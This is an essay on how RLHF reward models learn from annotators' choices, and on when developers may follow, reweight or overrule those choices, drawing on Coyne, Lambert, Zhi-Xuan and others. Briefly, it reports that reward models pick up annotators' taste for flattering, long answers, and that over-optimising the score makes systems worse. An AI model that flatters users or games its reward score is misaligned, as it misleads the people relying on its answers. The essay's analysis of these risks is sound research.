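# Which human preferences a reward model should follow, and which it may correct

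## What a reward model learns from human choices

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another AI system. Developers train it on people's judgements of outputs, usually comparisons between two answers to the same question, and then train the AI system to produce answers that score highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is one of several training stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The people who compare the answers are called annotators. Some are paid workers, and others are chatbot users who click on the answer they prefer.

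After pre-training, the first stage of its training, a language model continues a text with whatever words are likely to come next. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how two large models of the same size continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A Llama model that had only been pre-trained named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, which had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and other later training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. It would be hard to write a rule that picks out the second kind of answer, but people recognise it when they see it. They also find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one themselves, so developers ask them for comparisons.

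### From comparisons to scores

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the procedure in four steps. First, annotators rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where several annotators have ranked the same outputs, developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. Third, they fit a reward model to the result so that it can score any output, including the many that no person will ever see. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the AI system's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is at best an approximation of what people want, and training too hard to raise it makes the system worse, so developers also add constraints that keep the system close to its starting point. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the system directly on the comparisons, but they depend just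 as heavily on annotators.

The reward model is usually itself a language model, altered at its last layer so that it puts out a single number instead of a next word. To fit it, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. With a term added for the annotator's reliability, it reads:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(beta × (r_A − r_B))

Here P(A chosen over B) is the probability that an annotator who sees answers A and B picks A. r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, which measure how good each one is on a scale with no natural unit. Beta is the annotator's reliability, or how closely her choices follow her preferences. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability. In this formula, z is the expression in the brackets, and e is about 2.718. Zero becomes 50%, a large positive number comes close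 to 100%, and a large negative one close to 0%.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how reliably an annotator picks the answer with the higher reward using a parameter, beta, that is zero or higher. At zero the annotator picks at random, and the higher beta is, the more likely she is to pick the higher-reward answer. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lets beta go as low as −1 to cover workers who pick the worse answer on purpose. The ordinary reward model leaves beta out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1 for everyone.

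Suppose annotators compare A and B a hundred times and choose A 73 times. The sigmoid of 1 is 0.731, so the product of beta and the reward gap must be about 1. The data determine only this product, so they fit a beta of 1 with a gap of 1, a beta of 0.5 with a gap of 2, or a beta of 2 with a gap of 0.5. Careful annotators (high beta) who slightly prefer A can therefore produce the same choices as careless annotators (low beta) who strongly prefer it. Shejole and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by some number and dividing every beta by the same number leaves the probability of the data unchanged. They fix the scale by convention. Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the probability either, so a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

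The 73% is also ambiguous in another way. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes the usual interpretation of the formula, in which it gives the choice of an annotator drawn at random from the population. The figure could then mean that 73 of every 100 annotators are sure of A and the other 27 are just as sure of B. Other interpretations also fit the same data.

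For each comparison, the training program computes a loss, −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is larger the worse the reward model predicted the choice. It then changes the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. If the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 higher, and rises to 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. If people choose one answer 73 times out of 100, the average loss is lowest when that answer scores about 1 higher than the other, and the scores settle at that gap.

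That calculation uses only the question, two texts, and the annotator's choice between them. It usually leaves out even how strongly she preferred one text. For early versions of Anthropic's Claude, annotators marked their view on an eight-point scale from much better to much worse. Lambert's *Preference Data* reports that the developers still reduced each mark to a win or loss before training the reward model. A win also doesn't imply that the answer was good, since it only had to beat the one beside it, and both may have been wrong.

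### How developers collect feedback in 2026

Much of the human data comes from paid workers whom developers reach through specialised vendors. The developer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the data then arrive in weekly batches. Lambert describes a contract of about half a million dollars as small. The instructions usually stay private, though OpenAI published those for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 and later took them down. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

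Users also supply feedback, by choosing the better of two chatbot answers shown side by side or by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a single answer. Some companies train on these votes, while others use them only to compare models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, lists preference data among the material for Claude Opus 5's reinforcement learning. It also states that chats may enter training when a user sends feedback or gives permission. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions with products such as ChatGPT, subject to privacy settings, and data created by vendors and experienced professionals. It has no separate entry for comparisons, so readers can't tell from it how much of this material was used to train a reward model.

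Some of the feedback doesn't come from people. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and label the pair. For questions without a checkable answer, developers can have another AI model compare the responses, which is much cheaper than hiring people. Both companies disclose that they train on text from AI models, but that text may not include comparisons. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

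Whatever the source of the comparisons, annotators tend to favour longer answers, answers that open well, and answers that flatter the person who asked, though no one would write these preferences into an instruction sheet. A reward model that fits the comparisons closely will learn these preferences too.

### One click and four possible reasons

Suppose a man with a bad back asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller he can take. The first answer gives a range of doses, explains when the lower end is safer, and advises him to see a doctor if the pain lasts, with a list of questions to ask. The second answer is three short, friendly sentences that give one dose and don't mention a doctor. An annotator reads both and chooses the second, though nobody at the company has checked the dose.

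If the two answers had equal scores before, training on her click raises the second answer's score and lowers the first's. The change is the same whatever caused the click, and there are at least four possible causes.

She may simply have liked the plain tone because lists of conditions tire her and she would rather just be told the answer. That preference is hard to call a mistake, since it concerns how she wants people or machines to talk to her, so the reward model should presumably follow it. But the model's scores will also shape answers to people who want the conditions spelled out, and it isn't obvious how much her taste should influence those answers.

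A rater may also choose an answer without noticing that it gives the wrong dose of a drug. She wants an accurate answer as much as anyone does, and would take back her choice at once if a pharmacist pointed out the error. Following her choice would therefore work against the accuracy she wanted. This seems the easiest case for correction, but only for someone who already knows that the dose is wrong and that she overlooked it.

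She may instead have learnt to expect little from doctors. After years of short appointments in which nobody looked into her complaints, she hears "see a doctor" as a polite way of getting rid of her. That advice makes the first answer more useful to many patients, but not to her. She has understood the answer, and she may well be right about the doctors she has met. A system trained on enough choices like hers would stop sending people to doctors who could help them, and it would offer her no more than she has come to expect. But if the developers overrule her, they do roughly what she complains that doctors do, which is to decide that they understand her needs better than she does.

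The last possibility is that her instructions told her to penalise hedging. The first answer hedges, so she marked it down, though she would otherwise have picked it. Her click then reflects the wishes of whoever wrote the instructions. They may have had a good reason, such as an earlier version of the chatbot that buried simple facts under disclaimers, but they may not have been thinking of drug doses. Either way, a developer who treats the click as evidence of what people want is partly getting back what the instructions asked for. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course that accompanies the textbook, lists whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values as one of the field's open questions.

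### Preference, judgement and choice

Telling the four cases apart requires separating the annotator's preference, judgement and choice. Her preference is what she wants or values. Her judgement is her verdict on the two answers by some criterion, either her own or one from the instructions. Her choice is the answer she clicks, and only this choice enters the data.

| Reason for the click | Preference | Judgement | Choice |
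|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the plain tone | Plain speech | The second answer is better because it is plainer | Second |
| She missed a wrong dose | An accurate, safe answer | The second answer is better, which is false by her own standard | Second |
| She expects little from doctors | Relief, without relying on an appointment | The advice to see a doctor adds nothing | Second |
| Her instructions penalise hedging | Probably the first answer | The second answer fits the instructions better | Second |

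People who work on RLHF call their datasets "preference data", but strictly speaking the datasets record choices. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that a choice is not the same thing as a preference. An annotator can also make a judgement without having a matching preference. For example, she can decide which of two outputs is more harmful, as in Coyne's first step, while wanting neither.

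In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), Lambert, Gilbert and Zick trace how the field came to treat these things as the same. Reinforcement learning took much of its mathematics from control engineering, where the reward is a stable function that an engineer can write down, such as the energy a machine uses. RLHF kept the mathematics but replaced that function with a model of human preferences. The justification goes back to 1947, when von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a single numerical scale can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions. One condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In Lambert's view, essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift while people are labelling and depend on how the interface frames the question. That may be too strong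 a verdict on the practice. Lambert also calls the Bradley-Terry formula a useful approximation that often works well, but a formula can predict people's clicks well without revealing why they made them.

Following a judgement here means letting it move the reward model's scores toward the chosen response at full weight. Developers correct a judgement when they treat it differently because they think it doesn't show what should count. They might overrule it by dropping or reversing the comparison, reweight it so that it counts for less, or reinterpret it, for instance by attributing the choice to the response's tone rather than the dose it gives.

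Developers already make this sort of correction routinely. Coyne lists several decisions they face, including whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected responses and whether to test annotators' work against the developers' own labels. The method of Shejole and colleagues estimates a beta for each worker alongside the rewards. A worker with a beta near zero hardly affects the result, and the algorithm reverses the choices of a worker with a negative beta. This is sensible for people who click at random to collect their pay. But the method assumes that all workers share one set of rewards, so it can also give a low beta to someone with consistent but unusual preferences, and its output doesn't distinguish that person from a random clicker.

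Leaving every comparison unadjusted is also a decision. A developer who keeps beta at 1 for everyone gives equal weight to the overlooked dose, the liking for plain speech, the low hopes of doctors and the company's own instructions. Which of these should a reward model treat as decisive, which may its developers discount or correct, and what would justify doing so when they know only which response each person clicked?

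## Three reasons to follow an annotator's judgement

How a developer should treat a disagreement with an annotator depends on why he wanted her judgement. If he hired her to guess his own answer, she has guessed wrong. If he hired her because she knows something he doesn't, her answer should make him less sure of his own. If she has a right to decide the question, his disagreement may not matter. Coyne calls these three roles extension, evidence and authority. He argues that developers rarely make clear which one they have in mind, though it affects whom they should hire, what they should ask and what they may do with the answers.

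### Extension, evidence and authority

On the extension model, annotators apply the designers' views to cases that the designers have no time to look at. An annotator should answer as she thinks they would, even if she disagrees. A designer can freely overrule her choice, because it was useful only as a prediction of his own. Under this model, the annotator who marked down the first painkiller answer because her instructions told her to penalise hedging did her job well, even though she liked the answer.

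On the evidence model, the designers want to learn from the annotator either a fact, such as whether a dose is right, or what a community believes or prefers, such as whether most people in a country would find a joke offensive. Her judgement gives them a reason to believe something, and Coyne thinks it irrational to ignore that reason. They may overrule her if they have better evidence, but not merely because they see the matter differently. A pharmacist's correction, for example, easily outweighs the judgement of an annotator who didn't check the dose. But the annotator who expects little from doctors may know more than the designers about how appointments go for patients like her. Coyne appeals here to standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position can often see harms that outsiders miss.

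Unlike evidence, which counts because of what the annotator says, authority gives designers a reason to act because of who she is, without first convincing them that anything is true. A preference that gives designers this kind of reason is called an authoritative preference. Designers who think the annotators chose badly would normally still have to follow their choice, much as a town council carries out a referendum result that it campaigned against. Coyne limits this authority, so that a group deciding which outputs are harmful must use a reasonable reading of "harmful" and can't substitute a different question.

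| Model | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the work | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' labels or with other annotators | Usually by majority, treating disagreement as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare annotators with one another | Usually by majority |
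| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither comparison is suitable | Record the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither comparison is suitable | By a fair rule, with majority vote as the usual starting point |

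Agreement between annotators is a sensible check only if they are all looking for the same thing. A sample of a divided public ought to disagree, and a developer who drops people until the rest agree loses the differences of opinion the sample was meant to measure. Majority voting also loses information, because it records the same result whether 60% or 95% of a community finds a word offensive.

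Condorcet's jury theorem gives some mathematical support for majority voting on questions of fact. Suppose each annotator is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority of three is then right 65% of the time, a majority of eleven 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. So if most people overlook a wrong dose because the answer is well written, hiring more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Annotators who share an instruction sheet also probably don't make independent errors.

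### Three examples from 2022

Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors for it. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels, using 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. The researchers also graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts on a seven-point scale. Candidates then said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

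The researchers also set the criteria for a good answer. Annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but the researchers reversed that order for the final evaluations. The same answer could therefore win under one set of instructions and lose under the other, even if no annotator changed her mind.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Coyne relies on that sentence, but the list it comes from also includes the annotators and the customers who supplied the prompts. Annotators had to work out what the writer of each prompt wanted, which is closer to giving evidence. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, their instructions told them to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which is closer to giving their own preference.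 Extension fits how OpenAI selected the annotators better than it fits all of the annotators' work.

Coyne sees some of this mixture too. He uses the term self-defeat for cases where one part of a pipeline works against another, as when designers look for people who agree with them and also for people who can recognise offence that the designers might miss. He also suspects that vague instructions lead to fragmentation, where some annotators guess at company policy, others report community standards and others give their own opinion. This might partly explain why annotators disagree so often. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A separate group that OpenAI hired without the screening test agreed about 77% of the time, so these figures give no sign that screening made annotators agree more.

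Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic did nearly the opposite. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They spot-checked the workers' writing rather than filtering workers by agreement, because they guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well. They hoped that a varied crowd would make up for individual mistakes. Coyne classes this as evidence.

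When Bai and colleagues checked afterwards, the workers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That would be a poor result if the workers were meant to extend the researchers' judgement, but not necessarily if their choices were meant as evidence, since workers who always agreed with the researchers would have told them nothing new. The workers' handling of facts was a clearer problem. The researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Bai and colleagues concluded that human feedback may be the wrong way to train for honesty once errors become subtle enough.

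Coyne argues that the researchers defeated their own purpose here too. He writes that they discussed hard cases with workers in a Slack channel, which diluted the workers' independent judgement. This criticism seems weakly supported, because Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and hear about problems.

One of Coyne's two examples of authority comes from outside RLHF. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) designed a method for building classifiers, such as programs that flag toxic comments. The method models each annotator who labelled a dataset. The developer then decides which characteristics the members of a jury should have. For a forum where most abuse targets women, for instance, the developer might give women half the seats. For each new comment, the system draws annotators who fit the seats, predicts their ratings and averages them.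 It repeats the draw many times and takes the median of the averages.

Gordon and colleagues argue that no classifier can satisfy every user, so its builder has to choose whom to listen to. Coyne counts this as authority because the justification is about who decides. But it is an odd sort of authority, because the system predicts the jurors' votes on a new comment without showing it to them, and a builder who dislikes the verdict can change the jury's composition. The jurors would have some real say only if the builder chose that composition on fair grounds and then didn't change it.

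### Why authority and extension cannot be combined

Coyne considers it inconsistent to mix authority and extension. Annotators can have authority only if they represent the public independently of the designers. Extension removes that independence because it requires designers to pick annotators who agree with them, train those annotators on worked examples and overrule them when they stray. Designers who want to grant authority can still write the question and choose the rule for counting votes, as a government does when it sets up an independent agency, but they must not intervene after that.

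If the designers want whatever the public wants, however, extending their wishes and obeying the public would produce the same labels. The difference appears when the designers change their minds. If they were only acting on their own wish to please the public, they can drop it and relabel the data, which they can't do if the public has authority. Coyne allows evidence to be nested within extension in a similar way, since designers who want to track some independent standard of harm should hire people who are good at tracking it. One of his examples of evidence could be read this way. In 2022, DeepMind's researchers asked annotators whether a chatbot had broken rules such as a ban on financial advice, so the designers chose the standard and the annotators reported on it.

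Authority can be combined with evidence more easily. In an example Coyne borrows from the philosopher David Estlund, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the jurors were chosen at random. Finding the truth and representing the community can still conflict, since a juror may think her community wants a verdict that doesn't match the truth.

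A company also has a motive to blur the roles. It can present its annotators as independent experts, or as representatives of the public, while still making the final decisions itself. If the system then does harm, other people seem to share the blame. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering". In his view, one advantage of extension is that it leaves the developers plainly responsible.

### Which model suits which question

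Coyne would split annotation into separate qualities, each with its own pipeline, and choose a model for each by first asking what makes an answer right. If that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, annotators should supply evidence about the facts. If it depends on a community's beliefs or values, they should supply evidence about those. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and nothing else settles the matter, he would use the extension or authority model.

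Coyne's example of factual accuracy is whether a stated medicine dose is correct, which is nearly the same as the painkiller case. Designers know no more about doses than annotators do, so they should look for good evidence, and that evidence justifies overruling the annotator who missed the error. For the same reason, ordinary annotators probably shouldn't be checking doses at all. His example of offensiveness is whether a system may repeat offensive words from popular songs. He thinks this depends on community standards, so designers should find out what the community thinks rather than rely on their own judgement.

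Coyne argues that designers should decide a chatbot's style, because its tone is part of the company's product and affects the company's reputation. Annotators may know what customers like, but as outsiders they have no standing to decide. This is surprising in the case of the annotator who prefers plain speech, because her preference looked like the easiest to follow. Coyne seems right about how a chatbot should talk to the public in general. But how it talks to her is surely partly her business, whether or not her tastes are representative. Coyne's account covers authority to decide on behalf of a public and leaves out this personal authority, which is also hard to respect in a reward model that many people share.

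Coyne wants annotators to have authority on politically controversial questions. He asks whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks the decision to refuse needs democratic input. It would be safer to separate these two questions, as his own advice to split up annotation suggests. Evidence should settle who won, and a representative group might decide whether a chatbot should discuss elections. If the group decided both, it could vote for a false answer.

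*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) supports the case for using separate scores by criticizing RLHF for treating all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. But someone still has to decide how much accuracy should count against tone when the scores guide one system. Coyne replies that any method involves such a weighting, and that developers can also ask whether this decision calls for extension, evidence or authority. That reply is fair, but it doesn't settle what the weights should be.

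### Could annotators have authority?

Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has authority over anyone just because she has the job. He suggests that a group of annotators could acquire authority, but the group must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the designers or their company probably have to consent to its authority over them.

The groups from 2022 fail the first condition. Of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators don't represent the people the system will affect. They also report that OpenAI couldn't hire contractors by demographic criteria for legal reasons, which would make a balanced sample harder to put together.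 At Anthropic, roughly 20 workers from a US pool had produced about 80% of the data when Bai and colleagues assessed them.

Groups this small could miss a minority view even if they were drawn at random. If a tenth of the population holds some view, there is a 12% chance that nobody in a random group of 20 holds it. In a group of 40 the chance falls to 1.5%.

A company could recruit annotators better than this, and paying them wouldn't rule out giving them authority, since jurors and legislators are paid too. But it matters who can stop the pay, and why. An annotator who loses work when she disagrees with the researchers has good reason to guess what they think. A developer who wanted to give annotators authority would have to select them at random, pay them the same whatever they chose, and not dismiss anyone for unexpected answers. He could still remove people who click at random, but only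 with a test that doesn't depend on their opinions. Even Anthropic's check on writing would probably favour the well educated, making the group less representative of the public.

He would also need to know which public to sample. Ouyang and colleagues list the company, its customers, the customers' users and everyone else the system may affect. A good sample of Americans wouldn't represent a user in Manila, and even a good sample of users would leave out people who never use a chatbot but are affected by what it writes about them.

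The second condition is harder to assess, because designers seldom give explicit consent. Coyne thinks we can infer it from how they set up the role and word the instructions. That inference seems generous if they keep the power to drop or reweight comparisons afterwards. A more convincing sign would be a public commitment, before anyone sees the results, to train on whatever the group decides within stated limits.

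Making authority depend on consent is also somewhat awkward. If a company can avoid being bound by refusing, its reason to obey looks more like the reason to keep a promise than like respect for who the annotators are. Coyne could answer that a company ought to consent on high-impact political matters because it should not decide them alone. I find it plausible that the company therefore owes somebody a say, but Coyne would need a further argument to show that it owes this to a group of annotators.

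Representativeness isn't enough either. A good opinion poll has a representative sample, but a politician who goes against its results hasn't disobeyed anyone. Coyne compares annotators to a "mini-legislature" and cites philosophers who would choose representatives by lot. But legislators know that they are making a decision, and they can hear arguments and question one another before they vote. An annotator compares two texts on her own, perhaps without knowing how her choice will be used.

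Authority might fit better at an earlier stage, when the principles for judging outputs are written. In constitutional AI, a language model does the annotators' work of comparing outputs, following written principles. The designers usually write these, but in a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, they are written by an outside body, chosen for example because it is representative. People can debate a principle in a way they can't debate a hundred thousand comparisons.

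Even a fair procedure can have a bad result. A majority can outvote a minority whose members use the same model, and Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms, so the legitimacy of a process doesn't guarantee the quality of its results. They also doubt that present practice has much legitimacy, because in their view aligning a system to aggregate preferences means aligning it to whichever preferences happened to be sampled within the annotation budget.

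### Standards in place of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. It proposes aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant or a self-driving car. The people with a stake in the system would negotiate those standards, and preferences would serve only as evidence of what the standards require.

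The argument starts from the premise that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. Someone may prefer a flat near her mother because she wants to look after her. If her mother moves away, she no longer prefers that flat.

The next premise is that people's preferences vary with time, context and company, and don't themselves determine which version a system should serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system could sometimes aim at what a person would want if she were better informed. But preferences can also drift, or change because people deliberately take up a new way of life or adapt to oppressive surroundings. In those cases, the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one.

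They add that some preferences are unacceptable. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, covers how to act on one's preferences under uncertainty but not which preferences to have, so a user who coherently wants to hurt someone doesn't violate it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that when an annotator marks one answer as more helpful or less harmful, she is usually judging how well it meets a criterion, rather than what she would want as a user. They call this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement. If they are right, RLHF already trains systems to meet standards, although developers call them preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should openly treat those standards as the target.

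This last premise fits paid annotation fairly well. Even when InstructGPT asked annotators which answer they would rather receive, it specified that the answer came from a customer assistant, which is a role. The premise fits less well when users click on whichever answer they like. I think the first premise is true of most preferences, but it supports less than it seems to.

A patient may refuse an operation for poor reasons, and her refusal is still what counts. "Preferences aren't basic" implies "preferences aren't the target" only if we also assume that a preference matters solely as a sign of something deeper. Anyone who believes in authoritative preferences will reject that assumption.

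Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give some of this authority back in their description of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her understand them and leaves the choice to her. It respects the values behind her requests but may refuse to help her harm others. It still has to learn each user's preferences, because it can't assist her without knowing them.

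With many people, the usual proposal is to add their preferences up. Its best-known support is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that a numerical scale can represent each person's preferences, that another can represent the AI system's, and that everyone has the same beliefs about how likely things are. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system's scale must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

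U(x) = w_1 U_1(x) + w_2 U_2(x) + … + w_n U_n(x)

Here U(x) is the value the system assigns to outcome x, U_1(x) is the value of x on the first person's scale, and w_1 is that person's fixed weight. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which of these people she would be should give each possibility the same chance. But equal weights mean little unless the scales use the same unit, because doubling every value on one person's scale and halving her weight leaves the sum unchanged. Similarly, a reward model can't separate an annotator's reliability from the size of the reward gap.

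Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that comparing people's scales therefore needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide. They also object on practical grounds that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartial system for all of humanity has an incentive to do so, and that such a system would concentrate enormous power. Adding up people's answers can also measure the wrong thing. In one of their examples, most users report that they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. The total may show how much enjoyment the model would give, but not whether it should write the stories, and there might be good reason to give copyright holders a veto.

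### Who agrees on the standards?

Negotiation leaves open whose preferences count, because someone still has to decide who takes part, what happens if the talks fail and which refusals are reasonable. A standard for medical answers might be quite different depending on whether patients' groups, doctors or the company's lawyers had a veto.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues outline two ways to make an agreement fair. Everyone could bargain from a fair starting point and end up better off, or the agreement could include only standards that nobody could reasonably reject. They lean towards the second but leave the details open. If people can't agree, developers could use norms that people would hypothetically agree on. Groups could also run separate systems where those systems have little effect on outsiders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on a few norms more easily than on a single scale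 for ranking every outcome.

That last point is strong, because people who disagree about almost everything else can agree that a chatbot should give the right dose. But separate systems don't help a company that trains one reward model for everybody. Relying on hypothetical agreement is even riskier, because whoever predicts what people would accept in effect decides for them. If the designers make that prediction, the result may amount to extension. So the theory still needs an account of who has standing to set the standards. One possible answer is to let a representative body set them and use annotators' judgements as evidence of whether an output meets them.

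Several papers build on the proposal. *Positive Alignment* (2026) ties role-based standards to fair deliberation among those with a stake in the system, and asks how communities with different ideas of a good life could become real authors of the models that serve them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up the criticism of preferences as a target and adds that annotators' recorded judgements stay fixed while the world changes. An agreed standard would also go out of date unless people could revise it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the difficulty that each person has preferences at different time horizons and levels of abstraction, and it is unclear which are authoritative. Someone negotiating a standard could speak for what she wants now or for her longer-term commitments.

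Kazeev and Phan disagree more sharply. They also reject preferences as the target, but think negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. They cite an estimate that roughly 30% of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. They propose fixed minimum standards instead of a procedure. A system should aim for competence, which developers would measure by results, while remaining factually accurate, honest and lawful. It could adapt to local values only if it still met these standards. They grant that the standards come from a particular cultural tradition, but argue that each can be tested against something other than public opinion.

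This works well for the wrong dose, because the facts about the drug don't depend on what most people think. It works less well for some of the cases that worry Kazeev and Phan most. They note that 67 countries criminalise same-sex relations, but they define lawfulness as the predictable and impersonal application of rules, and courts could apply such a ban quite predictably. They also write that values such as gender roles have no external test and "must be aggregated", which leaves some of the hardest questions to the preferences they distrust.

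Both a negotiated standard and a fixed floor would let a developer overrule the annotator who missed the wrong dose, but neither gives him an obvious reason to overrule the one who prefers plain speech. Because both annotators chose the same response, he has to find out which of them made a mistake before he can apply any standard.

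## Telling a preference from a mistake

Suppose 73 out of 100 annotators choose the short, friendly painkiller answer (A) over the longer one with its conditions (B). As before, any reliability and reward gap with a product of about 1 would fit this split. A developer who sees only the choices could explain them in at least four ways, which don't all lead to the same scores.

| Possible explanation of the 73% | Reliability (beta) | Reward gap (A minus B) | Which answer should score higher |
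|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary annotators clearly prefer A | 1 | 1 | A, by a clear margin |
| Careful annotators slightly prefer A | 4 | 0.25 | A, by very little |
| Annotators systematically choose against their own preferences | −1 | −1 | B |
| 73 people firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B | Very high | Positive for some, negative for others | It depends how much each group counts |

Annotators can have negative reliability without deliberately picking what they don't want. If the dose in A is wrong and most annotators miss the error, they keep choosing A even though they want the accurate answer.

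More comparisons of the same kind help only a little. With many answers in the pool, a developer can learn from the data how large one reward gap is relative to another. But if the developer reversed the sign of every reward and every beta, the formula would still predict the same choices.

Asking the same people again is more useful. If 73 annotators are sure of A and 27 are sure of B, all of them will repeat their first choice. If each annotator instead has a 73% chance of picking A every time, she will give the same answer twice only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time, about what we would expect if they had an 80% chance of picking one of the answers each time. Slight preferences were so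 unstable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one answer much better.

Repetition only reveals inconsistency, though. An annotator who doesn't know that the dose is wrong will choose A on Monday and again on Thursday.

Another clue is whether the question has one correct answer or several. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) sorted 150 pairs of answers this way, and three annotators guessed how ten people would split between the two answers in each pair. A popular reward model's predictions correlated with these guesses at 0.80 for questions with one correct answer and 0.57 for questions with several. The researchers treat the splits as real disagreement rather than noise. That is reasonable when there are several good answers, but when there is only one, disagreement usually means that somebody is wrong. The painkiller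 question is of both types, because the safe dose is a matter of fact but there are many acceptable ways to explain it.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the difficulty isn't specific to one formula. They describe a person using two components. Her reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation according to how much she wants it. Her planner, p, turns that reward function into behaviour, and it includes all her skill, carelessness and bias. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her behaviour, π, which is a complete list of what she would do in every situation:

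p(R) = π

An observer who knows a person's behaviour π perfectly still has to work out both her reward function R and her planner p, the process that turns R into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is almost trivial, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. So even if a developer knew how an annotator would click in every possible comparison, that knowledge alone wouldn't let him rule out any theory of what she wants.

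Choosing the simplest theory that fits, as Occam's razor recommends, does not rule out all the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three absurd theories are about as simple as any theory can be. One is that the annotator wants nothing and just happens to click as she does. Another is that she wants exactly what she clicks and never makes a mistake. The third is that she wants the opposite of everything she clicks and fails every time.

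These theories are simple because, given any theory that fits, you can run its planner on its reward function to get π, then turn π into any of the three with a few more lines of code. The true theory is probably longer, since it has to specify how her errors work, such as how much a confident tone sways her and on which subjects. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it. They point out that biases are irregular. In one experiment, irrelevant digits changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

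The true theory provably has a counterpart of about the same length that reverses both the planner and the reward function. Changing the sign of every reward and every beta is a special case of this reversal. Preferring simple theories therefore doesn't even rule out that the annotator wants the opposite of what she seems to want.

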